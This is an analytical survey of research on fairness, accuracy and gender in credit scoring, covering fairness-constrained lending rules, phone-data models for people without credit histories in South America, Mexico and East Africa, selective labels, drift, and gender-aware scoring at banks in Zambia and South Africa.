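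In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied decisions on whether to detain defendants before trial and proved a related result, that under each of three common fairness constraints the best rule sets a separate cut-off for each group. They pointed out that such rules conflict with treating everyone equally regardless of race. In lending, a man refused a loan at 20% risk has a reasonable complaint if the lender approved a woman at the same risk. She might reply that with a single cut-off for everyone, a woman who would repay has a 55% chance of a loan, compared with 74% for a man who would repay.

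### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out when levelling down is the only way to narrow a gap. They define a group's error as the average loss from the algorithm's mistakes about its members. One outcome beats another if neither group's error is larger, the gap between the errors is no larger, and at least one of the three is smaller. The fairness-accuracy frontier is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome beats. Anyone who cares about fairness or accuracy should choose a point on the frontier, and which point they choose will depend on how they weigh the two.

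The shape of the frontier depends on the data. Take the rule that is best for group A and the rule that is best for group B. The data are "group-balanced" if group A has the lower error under the first rule and group B has the lower error under the second. With such data, a change that makes both groups worse off is never justified, even if it narrows the gap between their errors. In a credit example from Liang and colleagues, frequent changes of address are a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions.

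If one group has the lower error under both rules, the data are "group-skewed". This is likely when the same facts predict repayment for everyone but lenders measure them better for one group, as when one group has thick credit files and the other has thin ones. The frontier then has an extra stretch where the gap between the two groups' errors narrows only because both errors rise.

One of their numerical examples shows how much accuracy a lender can lose by equalizing error rates across groups. A yes-or-no score is wrong about 25% of group A and 33% of group B, and following the score is the best rule for both. If the lender doesn't know who belongs to which group, the figures imply that the two error rates become equal only when it ignores the score entirely, which makes it wrong about half of each group.

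A lender that knows each applicant's group can do better by following the score for group B and ignoring it for some members of group A, so that it misjudges 33% of each group. Liang and colleagues proved that whenever an algorithm can use group membership, the worse-off group has the lowest error that the data allow at every point on the frontier. However, the gap between the groups then narrows only because the better-off group's error rises.

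The worked example fits this pattern. If each approved defaulter counts as 85 and each refused repayer as 15, the lender's average error is 7.7 for men and 9.1 for women. The lender already uses the best rule for each group, so it can equalise the errors only by refusing 280 men who would repay, which costs it 1,400. The better data on women cut their error to 8.35 and leave the men's unchanged.

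These errors measure the lender's losses, so lending to a woman with a 20% risk of default counts as a mistake, even though she will probably repay and may value the loan highly. Liang and colleagues' theory works with any measure of loss, and they leave the choice to whoever applies it.

Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of participants chose a more equal division of money that left everyone with less. Probably few of them would make the same choice if it meant refusing loans to people who would repay.

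### Lending too freely

A loan can also hurt the borrower. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modeled this with credit scores that rise after repayment and fall after a default. They used the term "active harm" for cases where a lending rule lowers a group's average score.

In their simulation, a repaid loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default takes away 150, so a loan raises the expected score if the default risk is below one third. They applied the model to American credit scores from 2003 for white and black borrowers, 18% of whom were black. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity led it to make so many loans to black borrowers that their average score fell. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the lender was stricter with everyone and black borrowers' average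 score did not fall. Under equal opportunity, it did not fall in either case.

The size of the group helps to explain this. Under demographic parity, the lender keeps raising the common approval rate $\beta$ as long as

$$g_A\,u_A(\beta) + g_B\,u_B(\beta) > 0$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the groups' shares of applicants and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the profits on the next applicant from each. In the worked example the shares are equal and the profits are 5 and −5 for every rate from 50% to 70%, which is why the lender was indifferent. If women were a fifth of the applicants, the sum would be positive and the lender would raise them to 70%. So a small group is more likely to get too many loans under demographic parity, while a large one is more likely to see the other group levelled down.

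Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, the extra loans in the worked example do no harm on average. A woman with a 20% risk of default gains an average of 30 points on her credit score, although the 40 women who default lose 150 each. If a default lowered her score by 300 points, the average gain would be zero. In Kenya, where a late payment stays on the credit bureau's record for five years, the loss from defaulting on a phone loan may well be more than twice the gain from repaying it.

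Liu and colleagues also proved that an unconstrained lender never causes active harm, provided it needs a higher chance of repayment to profit from a loan than the borrower needs to benefit from it. This condition is plausible for a bank that loses the whole sum when a borrower defaults, but much less so for a lender that relies on late fees, as Kutchova does in Malawi. Such a lender may profit from borrowers its loans hurt, with or without a fairness constraint.

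Two more of their results matter for borrowers with thin files. If a lender systematically underestimates a group's ability to repay, fairness constraints are more likely to do good because there is more room for extra loans to help. Equal opportunity can reduce lending to the group with fewer approvals when that group is sharply divided into good and bad risks, so that the lender already approves a larger share of its repayers than of the other group's.

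As an alternative, they suggest limiting how much profit the lender gives up and, within that limit, choosing the loans that help the disadvantaged group most. This requires a reliable estimate of how a loan affects a borrower. Their model assumes this estimate, and randomised trials can measure the effect.

Results over longer periods depend even more on the assumptions. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated many rounds of lending with almost the same credit scores. Demographic parity first hurt the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. Whether a fair rule beat an unconstrained one depended on the starting conditions.

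### What simulations have found

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from Hardt and colleagues, who used the same 2003 data on about 300,000 scores from four ethnic groups. They assumed a lender that breaks even at a default risk of 18% and calculated how much of the maximum profit it would keep under each rule.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
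| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates of both kinds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Hardt and colleagues found that equal opportunity cost a lender less than a quarter as much as demographic parity. In the worked example, the two cost about the same, largely because men and women have similar overall default rates (12% and 16%). Hardt and colleagues modelled a simplified lender and counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan. Their 18% cut-off corresponds to a risk of only about 2% on a new loan.

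A fairness constraint can also harm the group it should protect while reducing the lender's accuracy only slightly. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) used American credit scores to test a rule that repayment rates must be equal across groups, both among approved applicants and among refused ones. Meeting the rule reduced the share of correct decisions from 88.2% to 86.8%. But before the rule was applied, 79% of approved black borrowers repaid, compared with 91% of approved white borrowers, so the lender had to become stricter with black applicants. The reported rates imply that their approval rate fell by roughly 15 percentage points.

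Lenders may be able to close some gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024) developed tests of whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, and a method for finding the variables responsible. They then "neutralise" one such variable by giving every applicant the same value for it, without retraining the model. In their data on retail borrowers, models that used gender failed the tests. Most models without gender passed, though some highly flexible machine-learning models still failed. Neutralising a single variable could make a model pass while largely preserving its accuracy.

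Passing such a test is weak evidence of equality in a small sample. Hurlin and colleagues' main results come from the German credit dataset, which covers 1,000 applicants, though they repeated the exercise on a second, much larger dataset. With 500 women and 500 men and approval rates near 70%, a model with an observed gap of almost 6 percentage points would pass. They found that training settings had a strong effect on fairness, so a lender could make a fair model unfair through routine retuning.

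*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (Bansal, 2025) estimated the cost in money using invented applicants. At an interest rate of 10% and a loss of 70% on each default, every model lost money. The unconstrained model lost $180,000. Demographic parity increased the loss to $398,000 when applied to gender and $450,000 when applied to race. Equal opportunity increased it to $404,000 for gender and $365,000 for race. A model that didn't use gender or race lost the least, $154,000, and had a smaller gap between women and men than the unconstrained model. Bansal cautions that real data may contain stronger proxies for gender and race than the invented data did.

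These figures are weak evidence of what fairness costs a profitable lender, because a lender with these models would do better to make no loans at all. That suggests its cut-offs were far too loose. Bansal's reported returns imply that the constrained models lent 30 to 50% more money than the unconstrained one, and when the average loan loses money, lending more usually adds to the loss. None of the fairer models made a profit unless the interest rate was at least 20% and the default loss was at most 50%, and the best of them earned 3.8%.

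The most recent test shows that a fairness tool can equalise groups by treating all of them worse. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a widely available tool that sets a separate cut-off for each group after training, in eight evaluations, two of them on lending. On 100,000 loans from the American company Lending Club, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest, although the real ratio was 1.44. The tool brought the predicted ratio down to 0.97 by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter. The original model had predicted it for under 4%, and the real default rate was 20%. In a set of American farm loans, the tool raised predicted defaults from about 2% to between 16 and 19%, against a real rate of 5%.

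A lender that refused everyone the tool flagged would turn away far more people at every income level. The constraint may not be the cause, because the tool, unlike the original model, also gave equal weight to catching defaulters and approving repayers. Narla did not test that weighting without the constraint.

Across all eight evaluations, the tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 percentage points, and most of the failures came from measuring very small groups. The tool widened the gap in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 5 points. All four were lending models, and the largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. A lender should therefore measure its gap before trying to correct it, and afterwards check each group's approval rate as well as the ratio between the rates.

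Fang and colleagues found that, in mortgage data, women whom a model refused had to improve their finances more than refused men to win approval, even when the model met the standard fairness measures. Accounting for this effort in training cut the difference by more than half, with modest changes in accuracy.

Few of these data come from places like Kenya or Malawi. In *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems*, Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues (2024) selected five public datasets, none of them African, that record traits such as sex and age. They include 690 Australian credit card applications, 30,000 card customers in Taiwan in 2005, the 1,000 German applicants, and 8,755 customers of a financial technology company in Central Asia. The Australian data record whether the lender approved each application, not whether the applicant repaid, so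 a model trained on them learns to copy the lender's past decisions.

A lender in Nairobi could try to fill in the worked example's table from its own records, but because of selective labels it would have to guess the bottom two rows, which cover the people it refuses.

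## How accurately models score people with no credit history

A lender can sort applicants by risk only if its data includes something related to repayment. For people with no credit history, researchers have looked for such data in phone records, app purchases and airtime top-ups. They usually train a model on some past borrowers and calculate its AUC on the rest.

### Phone records in South America

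Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, studied a phone company in a middle-income South American country that was moving customers from prepaid to monthly billing, a form of credit worth about $30 a month. To learn who would pay, the company invited customers with all kinds of credit records, including none, to switch. Of the 7,068 who accepted, 11% fell more than 15 days behind and lost the service.

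Björkegren and Grissen calculated roughly 5,500 indicators from each customer's calls and texts over about 16 weeks before the switch. These included how regularly the person texted, whether their calls were increasing, and how far they travelled. They had no data on top-ups or mobile money. They divided the customers at random into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing.

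A random forest (a method that averages many decision trees) trained on phone data worked about equally well for customers with and without a credit bureau file. Its AUC was 0.719 for the 1,025 customers without a file and 0.708 for the others. Most of the files were thin, and the best model that used only bureau records had an AUC of 0.565, little better than guessing.

The study also found that the riskiest fifth of customers defaulted 2.8 times as often as the safest fifth. That figure comes from a more cautious model, designed to hold up better over time, with an AUC of about 0.62. Among customers with a bureau file, 12% defaulted. If the company had accepted only the half this model rated safer, 8.3% of them would have defaulted, compared with 9.7% if it had used the bureau's records. Applying the same cutoff to customers without a file would have given a default rate of 6.6% among those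 accepted.

A phone bill differs from a loan because a customer who doesn't pay loses phone service. The customers Björkegren and Grissen studied also spent more on their phones than the country's average user. But when the researchers deleted records to imitate lighter users, accuracy didn't begin to fall until spending was down to around $1 a month.

### App orders in Mexico

The largest of these studies on people without a credit score is from Mexico. For *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (2024), Chioda, Gertler and colleagues worked with RappiCard, a credit card company that the delivery app Rappi owns jointly with a bank. RappiCard had used simple rules to approve 136,062 of 686,277 applicants, none of whom had a conventional credit score. The researchers kept the 123,042 who had held the card for at least 120 days after their first purchase. They counted anyone more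 than 60 days late as a defaulter, trained a model on a random 80% of these cardholders and tested it on the other 20%.

The AUC was 0.752. The most useful data were details that did not depend on purchases, such as the applicant's device, operating system, email provider and gender, which a later section covers. Without these details the AUC fell to 0.709. It fell to 0.724 without the records of what people ordered, and hardly changed without neighbourhood statistics.

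Models also have little data on customers who rarely use the app. When Chioda and colleagues trained a separate model for each fifth of customers, the AUC was 0.707 for those with two orders or fewer and 0.777 for those with 27 or more.

An Indian study by Agarwal, Alok and colleagues (2023) used phone data, call logs, bank statements and salary slips. Its models had an AUC of 0.674 for borrowers without a credit history and 0.738 for borrowers with one. The model for borrowers with a history could also use credit bureau data, so the gap doesn't show that people without a history are less predictable from the same information.

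Studies in middle-income countries typically report AUCs between 0.61 and 0.76, according to Chioda and colleagues, but most of the borrowers in those studies had credit scores. Small differences within that range mean little, since one study may count a borrower as a defaulter when a payment is 15 days late and another when it is 60 days late.

### Less data, or another country's data

Many lenders can't get full phone records, and some would rather collect less to protect privacy. Shema (2019), in *Effective credit scoring using limited mobile phone data*, studied a leading phone company in Rwanda. According to Mwesigwa and colleagues, Shema found that airtime top-ups alone predicted repayment about as well as much more extensive customer data.

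Dushimimana, Wambui and colleagues (2020) also worked with limited data in *Use of Machine Learning Techniques to Create a Credit Score Model*. They analysed three million airtime loans from ComzAfrica, which operates in 16 countries in Africa and Asia and does not receive its customers' age or gender. The company collects the debt when the customer next tops up. Only about 1% of the loans defaulted, but nearly half of the 41,391 customers counted as defaulters because the average customer borrowed 73 times.

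A random forest predicted default best, but Dushimimana and colleagues found that when fewer than 2% of loans default, a lender earns more by lending to everyone than by using the model. The model helps when defaults are common. The lender could break even at a default rate of 32% with it, compared with 8% without it.

Models are likely to be less accurate for lenders with few past loans. The best model in *Mobile Phone Usage Data for Credit Scoring* (2020), which used the records of 2,503 customers, had an AUC of 0.62.

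A lender entering a new country has no past loans there. Mwesigwa and colleagues mention a phone-based loan that Speakman and co-workers launched in one East African country using data from another. Speakman adds, in the abstract of the talk *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, that such a lender also doesn't know what its new borrowers will be like.

If the lender knew how borrowers in the new country differed from its existing ones, it could reweight its old data. Suppose 10% of its existing borrowers top up daily, but 30% of borrowers in the new country will. When it trains the model, the lender can give each existing borrower who tops up daily a weight of 3 and every other borrower a weight of 7/9. This works only if borrowers who top up daily are equally likely to default in both countries, and the lender can't check that until the new loans fall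 due.

### What an AUC of 0.75 means for an applicant

RappiCard's model is meant to work with a cut-off of 20%. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender using this cut-off and 200 of them would default. If the model is calibrated and the scores of repayers and defaulters follow bell curves of equal width, the lender's results depend on the AUC.

| | AUC 0.63 | AUC 0.70 | AUC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
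| Approved, would repay | 474 | 516 | 547 |
| Approved, would default | 81 | 71 | 63 |
| Refused, would repay | 326 | 284 | 253 |
| Refused, would default | 119 | 129 | 137 |
| Default rate among approved | 15% | 12% | 10% |
| Share of refused who would repay | 73% | 69% | 65% |

With an AUC of 0.75, the lender cuts its default rate from 20% to 10%. Chioda and colleagues found a similar result in Mexico, where the model would have approved about 55% of the cardholders in the test, and 9.8% of that group defaulted.

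Almost two thirds of the applicants the lender refuses would have repaid, so a refusal is weak evidence that any one of them is a bad borrower. Refusing them still makes sense for the lender, because it would lose money on a group with a 35% default rate at a fee like M-Shwari's.

The table also shows how much unfairness a gap in accuracy can cause by itself. If women and men default equally often and the AUC is 0.75 for men and 0.70 for women, the lender approves 68% of the men who would repay and 65% of the women who would.

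### The people the lender refused

All these AUCs cover only people who got credit. RappiCard approved only a fifth of its applicants, so Chioda and colleagues had no repayment data on the rest. This problem, called selective labels, can produce a bad model that passes every test on the lender's own records.

Suppose 500 applicants top up their phones regularly and 500 do not. The lender approves everyone in the first group but only the 50 in the second whom a trusted shopkeeper has vouched for. In both groups, 10% of borrowers default. A model trained on these 550 loans predicts a 10% risk for everyone, regardless of top-ups. But 30% of the 450 applicants nobody vouched for would default. A lender that adopted the model would approve all of them, and testing it on past borrowers would not reveal the error.

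Selection also distorts comparisons between kinds of data. If a lender has already used a credit score to choose its borrowers, they will have similar scores, and the score will look useless among them. The South American study largely avoids this, because the phone company accepted people from across the range of bureau records. But the company chose only customers who used their phones enough, and those customers could decline the offer.

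One remedy is reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have behaved. The simplest version assumes they would default as often as approved borrowers with the same data. In the example, the estimate is again 10%, which repeats the mistake. Blattner and Nelson use a better version based on other debts, but it is not possible for people with no credit history.

The more reliable remedy is to lend to some of the refused applicants at random. In the example, the lender could approve 50 of the 450, see about 15 of them default, and count each of the 50 nine times when it retrains the model. If each loan is KSh 1,000 and the fee is 7.5%, the experiment costs about KSh 12,400 (roughly US$95). With 50 loans, the lender can estimate the default rate only to within about 13 percentage points, and narrowing that to 4 points takes about 500 loans. RappiCard plans a similar experiment,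 giving cards to a random sample of the people its new model rejects.

### Drift

The relation between the data and repayment can change after a lender trains its model, which is called drift. When it does, a test on randomly chosen borrowers from the same months as the training loans will overstate the model's accuracy. Björkegren and Grissen checked for this by training on customers who switched to monthly bills earlier and testing on those who switched later.

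| Model | AUC, random test | AUC, later customers |
|---|---|---|
| All phone indicators, random forest | 0.710 | 0.631 |
| All phone indicators, logistic regression | 0.760 | 0.595 |
| Cautious phone model, random forest | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| Cautious phone model, linear regression | 0.633 | 0.593 |
| Credit bureau records, logistic regression | 0.565 | 0.550 |

The logistic regression on phone data was the best model in the random test but lost most of its advantage on later customers. Conditions that affect everyone who joins in the same week, such as a bad month for the economy, can also affect calling patterns. A standard model may learn these effects, which don't help it score later customers. The cautious models compare customers only with others who joined in the same week.

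The test on later customers is rough because it covers a single period and uses only half the phone data, but a lender using the phone data should probably expect an AUC nearer 0.63 than 0.72. In the example of 1,000 applicants, about 15% of approved borrowers would then default. The Mexican test used a random split of cards issued to people who applied between late 2020 and late 2022, so its AUC of 0.752 may also be too high for later applicants.

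### Gaming

Borrowers can also change the data on purpose. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that some Kenyans cope with digital debts by changing SIM cards or by borrowing elsewhere to repay, and that default rates on digital loans have reached 40%. The phone history on a new SIM is almost empty and shows no missed payments.

Björkegren and Grissen argue that people who split their calls between several SIMs do not bias a model, as long as the habit is equally common when the model is trained and when it is used. That condition fails if people start switching SIMs because lenders are scoring them. A lender can respond by trusting new numbers less. Dushimimana and colleagues, for example, gave their models the length of time each customer had been on the network. Trusting new numbers less also lowers the scores of honest people who have just changed theirs.

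How regularly a person texts is easier to fake than the age of their phone number. It was among the indicators most closely related to repayment in the South American data, and anyone who knew this could text on a schedule. Travel and spending cost more to fake, so Björkegren and Grissen recommend relying on indicators like these.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight turned this advice into a method in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020). They estimate how hard it is for people to change each kind of behaviour, then choose the model's weights expecting people to respond to them. In a large field experiment in Kenya, the method made better decisions than standard machine learning. It is designed to work even when people know the rule. If it does so for real loans, a lender could tell applicants what counts towards their score.

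### An East African score that does not measure repayment

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) uses regional data from household surveys of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. The model predicts whether a person has a bank account, which 14% did. Its AUC of 0.869 looks better than any of the results above, but the regional data contain no loans, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts repayment.

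Kanziga and colleagues explain in the body of the paper that they treat having an account as a stand-in for a lender's decision about whom to consider at all. They argue that no public African data on defaults also cover gender, location, education and country. The abstract is less clear because it gives the 0.869 right after an AUC for credit card default in Taiwan, without explaining what the model predicts.

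The figure can't be compared with 0.719 or 0.752. Having a bank account depends heavily on schooling, phone access and type of job, the three strongest predictors in the data, and none of these shows whether a person repays. A lender that used the prediction to choose applicants would also exclude many of the people digital credit is supposed to reach, because the model predicted an account for people with primary schooling or less at only 2.5% of the rate for people with more education.

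The paper's result for thin files has a similar weakness. Kanziga and colleagues define the thin-file group by low education, having no phone and having no formal job, rather than by credit records. The AUC in this group was 0.840, but only about 37 of its 1,559 members in the test data had an account.

The researchers' only repayment data cover 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, where the AUC was 0.776. The inputs included six months of bills and payments, so this result doesn't apply to people without a credit history. The researchers had also planned to check real African loans made through the lending platform Kiva, but dropped this when time ran short.

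The paper's main contribution is a way to check whether a model's decisions are harder to explain for some groups than for others. The model adds a machine-learned correction $c$ to an ordinary scorecard's prediction $p$, and the share that comes from the scorecard is

$$\rho = \frac{p}{p + |c|}$$

Kanziga and colleagues class a prediction as driven by machine learning, and therefore hard to explain, if $\rho$ is below 0.7. This applied to predictions for 66% of rural people and 48% of urban people, and for 68% of people with primary schooling or less and 36% of those with more. There was no gap between women and men.

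These gaps depend on which outcome the researchers code as 1. A person with a 10% predicted chance of having an account and a correction of 0.05 has a $\rho$ of 0.10/0.15, or 0.67, so the prediction counts as hard to explain. If the model instead predicted the chance of *not* having an account, the same person would have a prediction of 90% and a $\rho$ of 0.90/0.95, or 0.95, which counts as fully explainable. The researchers acknowledge that the measure changes when the outcomes are swapped.

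Rural and less educated people probably fall into the hard-to-explain class largely because few of them have accounts. In a model of default, people with low predictions are the safe borrowers. In Taiwan, 12.5% of people in the hard-to-explain class defaulted, compared with 69.5% in the fully explainable class. The same check on real East African loans might find that lenders have the most trouble explaining decisions about the groups that repay best.

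## Whether to hide gender from the model: tests on lenders' records

Many lenders try to treat women fairly by leaving gender out of the model. Such a gender-blind model gives a woman and a man with the same data the same predicted risk. A gender-aware model either uses gender as an input or consists of separate models for women and men. Some countries forbid gender-aware models, while others, such as Mexico and the Dominican Republic, allow them.

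### Why the same record can mean different things

The case for letting a model use gender is that the same fact may predict repayment differently for women and men. *Gender-Intentional Credit Scoring* (Caire and Fernandez Vidal, 2024), a guide for lenders from the World Bank's financial inclusion group CGAP, points out that in many countries women are less likely than men to have land, a house or a car registered in their own name, even if their family has these things. Lacking registered property may therefore be a sign of higher risk in men but of little use in predicting whether women will repay.

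Suppose a lender knows only an applicant's gender and whether they own registered property. Equal numbers of people apply from each of the four resulting groups, and the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 15%.

| Applicants | Actual default rate | Gender-blind model | Model with one adjustment for gender | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with property | 10% | 10% | 14% | 10% |
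| Men without property | 30% | 22% | 26% | 30% |
| Women with property | 10% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Women without property | 14% | 22% | 18% | 14% |

The gender-blind model gives everyone without property the average risk of 22%, so the lender refuses the women because of the men's defaults. Adding gender as a single adjustment doesn't fix this. Women default 8 percentage points less often than men on average, so the adjusted model predicts a risk 8 points lower for every woman than for a man with the same property, which still leaves women without property above the cut-off. Only separate models for women and men reflect that lack of property matters much more for men.

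Sean Higgins, one of the researchers on the Mexican study of RappiCard, uses death rates to make the same point in the Financial Alliance for Women's *Gender-Differentiated Credit Scoring* (2020). Death rates rise much more sharply for men than for women around age 20, and a model that applies one average gender gap at every age will miss this.

Separate models for men and women each train on fewer borrowers, so they pick up more random error. Many machine-learning methods can find combinations such as "male and without property" in pooled data if gender is an input. Whether to use gender and whether to split the model are therefore separate questions.

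### Removing gender from a fintech lender's model

In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) used public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from a global fintech lender to simulate lending under different legal rules, including a ban on using gender like the one in the United States. The ban substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced the lender's profit. In one simulation, using gender cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged, according to *AI Bias*, a summary of the study from the Smith School of Business.

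Part of the explanation is that most of the borrowers were men, and a model trained to make as few errors as possible overall will fit men's patterns more closely. In this lender's data, men also tended to look stronger on attributes such as work experience, although women were the better credit risks.

When a conventional statistical model such as logistic regression leaves out gender, other variables absorb part of gender's effect. Kelley and colleagues traced the harm in machine-learning models to the training procedure, because removing gender changes which variables the procedure builds and keeps. The machine-learning models still discriminated less and were more profitable than the conventional ones.

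### Separate models in Mexico and the Dominican Republic

The Mexican study by Chioda and colleagues compared a pooled model that used gender with separate models for women and men. With a cut-off of 20%, the separate models approved 12.3% of the women whom the pooled model rejected and rejected 4.0% of the women it approved. Women's approval rate rose from 54.2% to 57.7%, while men's barely changed (54.8% and 54.6%). The AUC was 0.750 for the separate models and 0.752 for the pooled model, and the default rate among approved applicants was 10.2% for the separate models and 9.8% for the pooled model.

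Chioda and colleagues conclude that separate models make lending fairer at almost no cost, because they identify low-risk women whom the pooled model misses. Their figures support this only weakly. The separate models were slightly less accurate for women than the pooled model (AUC 0.740 against 0.744). The small rise in the default rate also matters more than it seems to, because it is averaged over the whole portfolio. The published rates imply that, among the roughly 24,600 people in the test data, the separate models approved about 300 more people and led to about 80 more defaults. That is more than one extra default for every four extra approvals, which is above the cut-off. Most of the women's gain may therefore come from more generous lending rather than better prediction.

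Whether the change was fairer also depends on the measure. The pooled model approved men at a rate 0.6 percentage points higher than women, while the separate models approved women at a rate 3.1 points higher than men, so the separate models did worse on demographic parity. Everyone in the data had already passed RappiCard's earlier rules, and Chioda and colleagues say this screening may have hidden differences between women and men.

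In an earlier project in the Dominican Republic, researchers including Chioda and Higgins used repayment records from a bank that lends to low-income women to build separate credit-scoring models for women and men. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *MIT Technology Review on IPA Study on Gender-Specific Credit Scoring* (2019), 93% of women scored higher under the separate models than under a pooled one. A few months later, Higgins put the share at about 80% when the separate models were compared with an equally sophisticated model that used gender as an input, and called the result preliminary.

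The number of women whose scores rise is a poor measure of how much women gain as a group. If the models with and without gender are both right about women's average risk, that average must be the same in both. So if predicted risk falls for 80% of women, it must rise for the other 20% by four times as much on average. The count also doesn't show how many women would cross the approval cut-off or whether they would repay.

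The researchers planned a trial to find out whether women benefit from the loans. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model*, they would score women under both models and offer loans at random to those whom only one model approved. J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, lists the results as forthcoming. Singhal and ElShazly (2026), in *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report from the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation (IFC), still described the evaluation as ongoing in May 2026. The 93% figure is therefore an early result from 2019, with no final result yet.

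### A bank in Zambia and a bank in South Africa

Caire and Fernandez Vidal report on a bank that changed its lending, AB Bank Zambia. Between 2012 and 2019, the bank made 57% of its microloans to women, and 5% of women's loans went bad, compared with 7% of men's. In 2019 it introduced a scorecard with 14 characteristics, including gender, which gave women extra points worth about 5% of the maximum score. Of the more than 16,500 loans made with the scorecard between 2020 and 2023, 60% went to women, and 3.5% of both women's and men's loans went bad.

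This is a before-and-after comparison, and the treatment of gender was not the only thing that changed. The scorecard was also new, and many of the riskier applicants it rejected went through the bank's slower traditional process instead, which lowered the default rate for both sexes. Caire and Fernandez Vidal cannot tell how much of the rise in women's share came from the extra points.

Their other case is a simulation involving TymeBank, a digital bank in South Africa that uses a gender-blind score for its "buy now, pay later" loans because of the country's credit law. Caire and Fernandez Vidal took about 15,000 past loans, 7% of which had gone bad, and examined which borrowers a lender could have approved if it wanted a bad-loan rate of 5%.

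| Rule | Women approved | Men approved | Women's bad loans | Men's bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-blind model, one cut-off | 78.6% | 78.9% | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| Model with gender as an input, one cut-off | 84.6% | 75.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| Gender-blind model, separate cut-offs | 88.5% | 68.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Separate models and cut-offs | 89.6% | 69.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Every gender-aware rule increases overall lending by 3 to 5 percentage points and approves fewer men. Using a separate model for each sex adds little beyond separate cut-offs. Everyone in this exercise had received a loan, so the results don't cover applicants the bank refused.

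### Whether better repayment proves a higher bar

Caire and Fernandez Vidal argue that women who receive loans are on average less risky than men who do, and conclude that women are held to a stricter standard. Lenders often report the same pattern. Fintech staff interviewed for *Mindsets and Management* (2025) said that women are more likely to repay on time but get fewer and smaller loans.

The argument is a version of Becker's outcome test for discrimination. The test's reasoning applies to the people a lender barely approves, but lenders and researchers usually compare averages for all borrowers. These averages can differ between men and women even when the lender applies a single fair cut-off, a problem known as inframarginality. Suppose a lender predicts risk correctly, approves everyone with a risk of 15% or less, and receives 1,000 applications from each sex.

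| Default risk | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 200 |
| 12% | 200 | 600 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 |

The lender approves 800 women and 800 men. Of these, 48 women (6%) and 80 men (10%) default. The cut-off is the same for everyone, but women repay better because more of them are far below it.

The comparison can even suggest bias against the wrong group. Suppose the lender dislikes men and refuses half of those with a 12% risk of default. It then approves 500 men, of whom 44 (8.8%) default. Women still repay better on average, so the lender appears to set a higher standard for women, even though the higher standard is for men.

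In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) studied 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test could give misleading results. They proposed a "threshold test", which estimates each group's cut-off and spread of risks together. Gaebler and Goel (2024) offer a simpler method in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*. They proved that, under a common assumption about how risk is distributed, comparisons of approval rates and success rates cannot both be wrong. If a lender approves women less often than men and the women it approves repay better, both comparisons suggest a higher bar for women, and under that assumption the conclusion is sound.

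Better repayment alone does not meet this standard. In the example that opens Caire and Fernandez Vidal's guide, a lender approves 73% of women and 67% of men, and 5% of the women's loans and 10% of the men's go bad. The approval rates suggest that the lender is stricter with men, but the repayment rates suggest that it is stricter with women, so these figures cannot show which group faces stricter requirements. Similarly, AB Bank's equal default rates after 2020 don't prove that its requirements for men and women became equal.

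The TymeBank records provide better evidence. If the bank's score were calibrated within groups, women and men with similar scores would default equally often. Caire and Fernandez Vidal divided the scores into five bands, and in four of them women defaulted less often than men, by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points. In the safest band, women defaulted slightly more often (2.5% against 1.9%). Because the bands are wide, the problem with averages partly remains within each one, but it is much smaller than in a comparison of all borrowers.

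In the simulation, replacing one cut-off with separate ones for men and women adds women who scored just below that cut-off and removes men who scored just above it. The published rates imply that roughly 11% of the added women defaulted, compared with roughly 16% of the removed men. A single cut-off at TymeBank therefore probably held women to a stricter risk standard than men.

### How much better women repay

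Claims that women repay better also need checking market by market. Singhal and ElShazly write that women borrowers do better than men on several measures. Their largest source is Eshandi, a lender in Zambia that scores mobile-money records from 0 to 1 and automatically approves anyone above 0.9. Among about 326,000 borrowers in 2024, women scored 0.0006 higher than men after adjusting for age and location. The gap among rural borrowers was 0.0012. Women and men did not differ on the part of the score that measures late payment.

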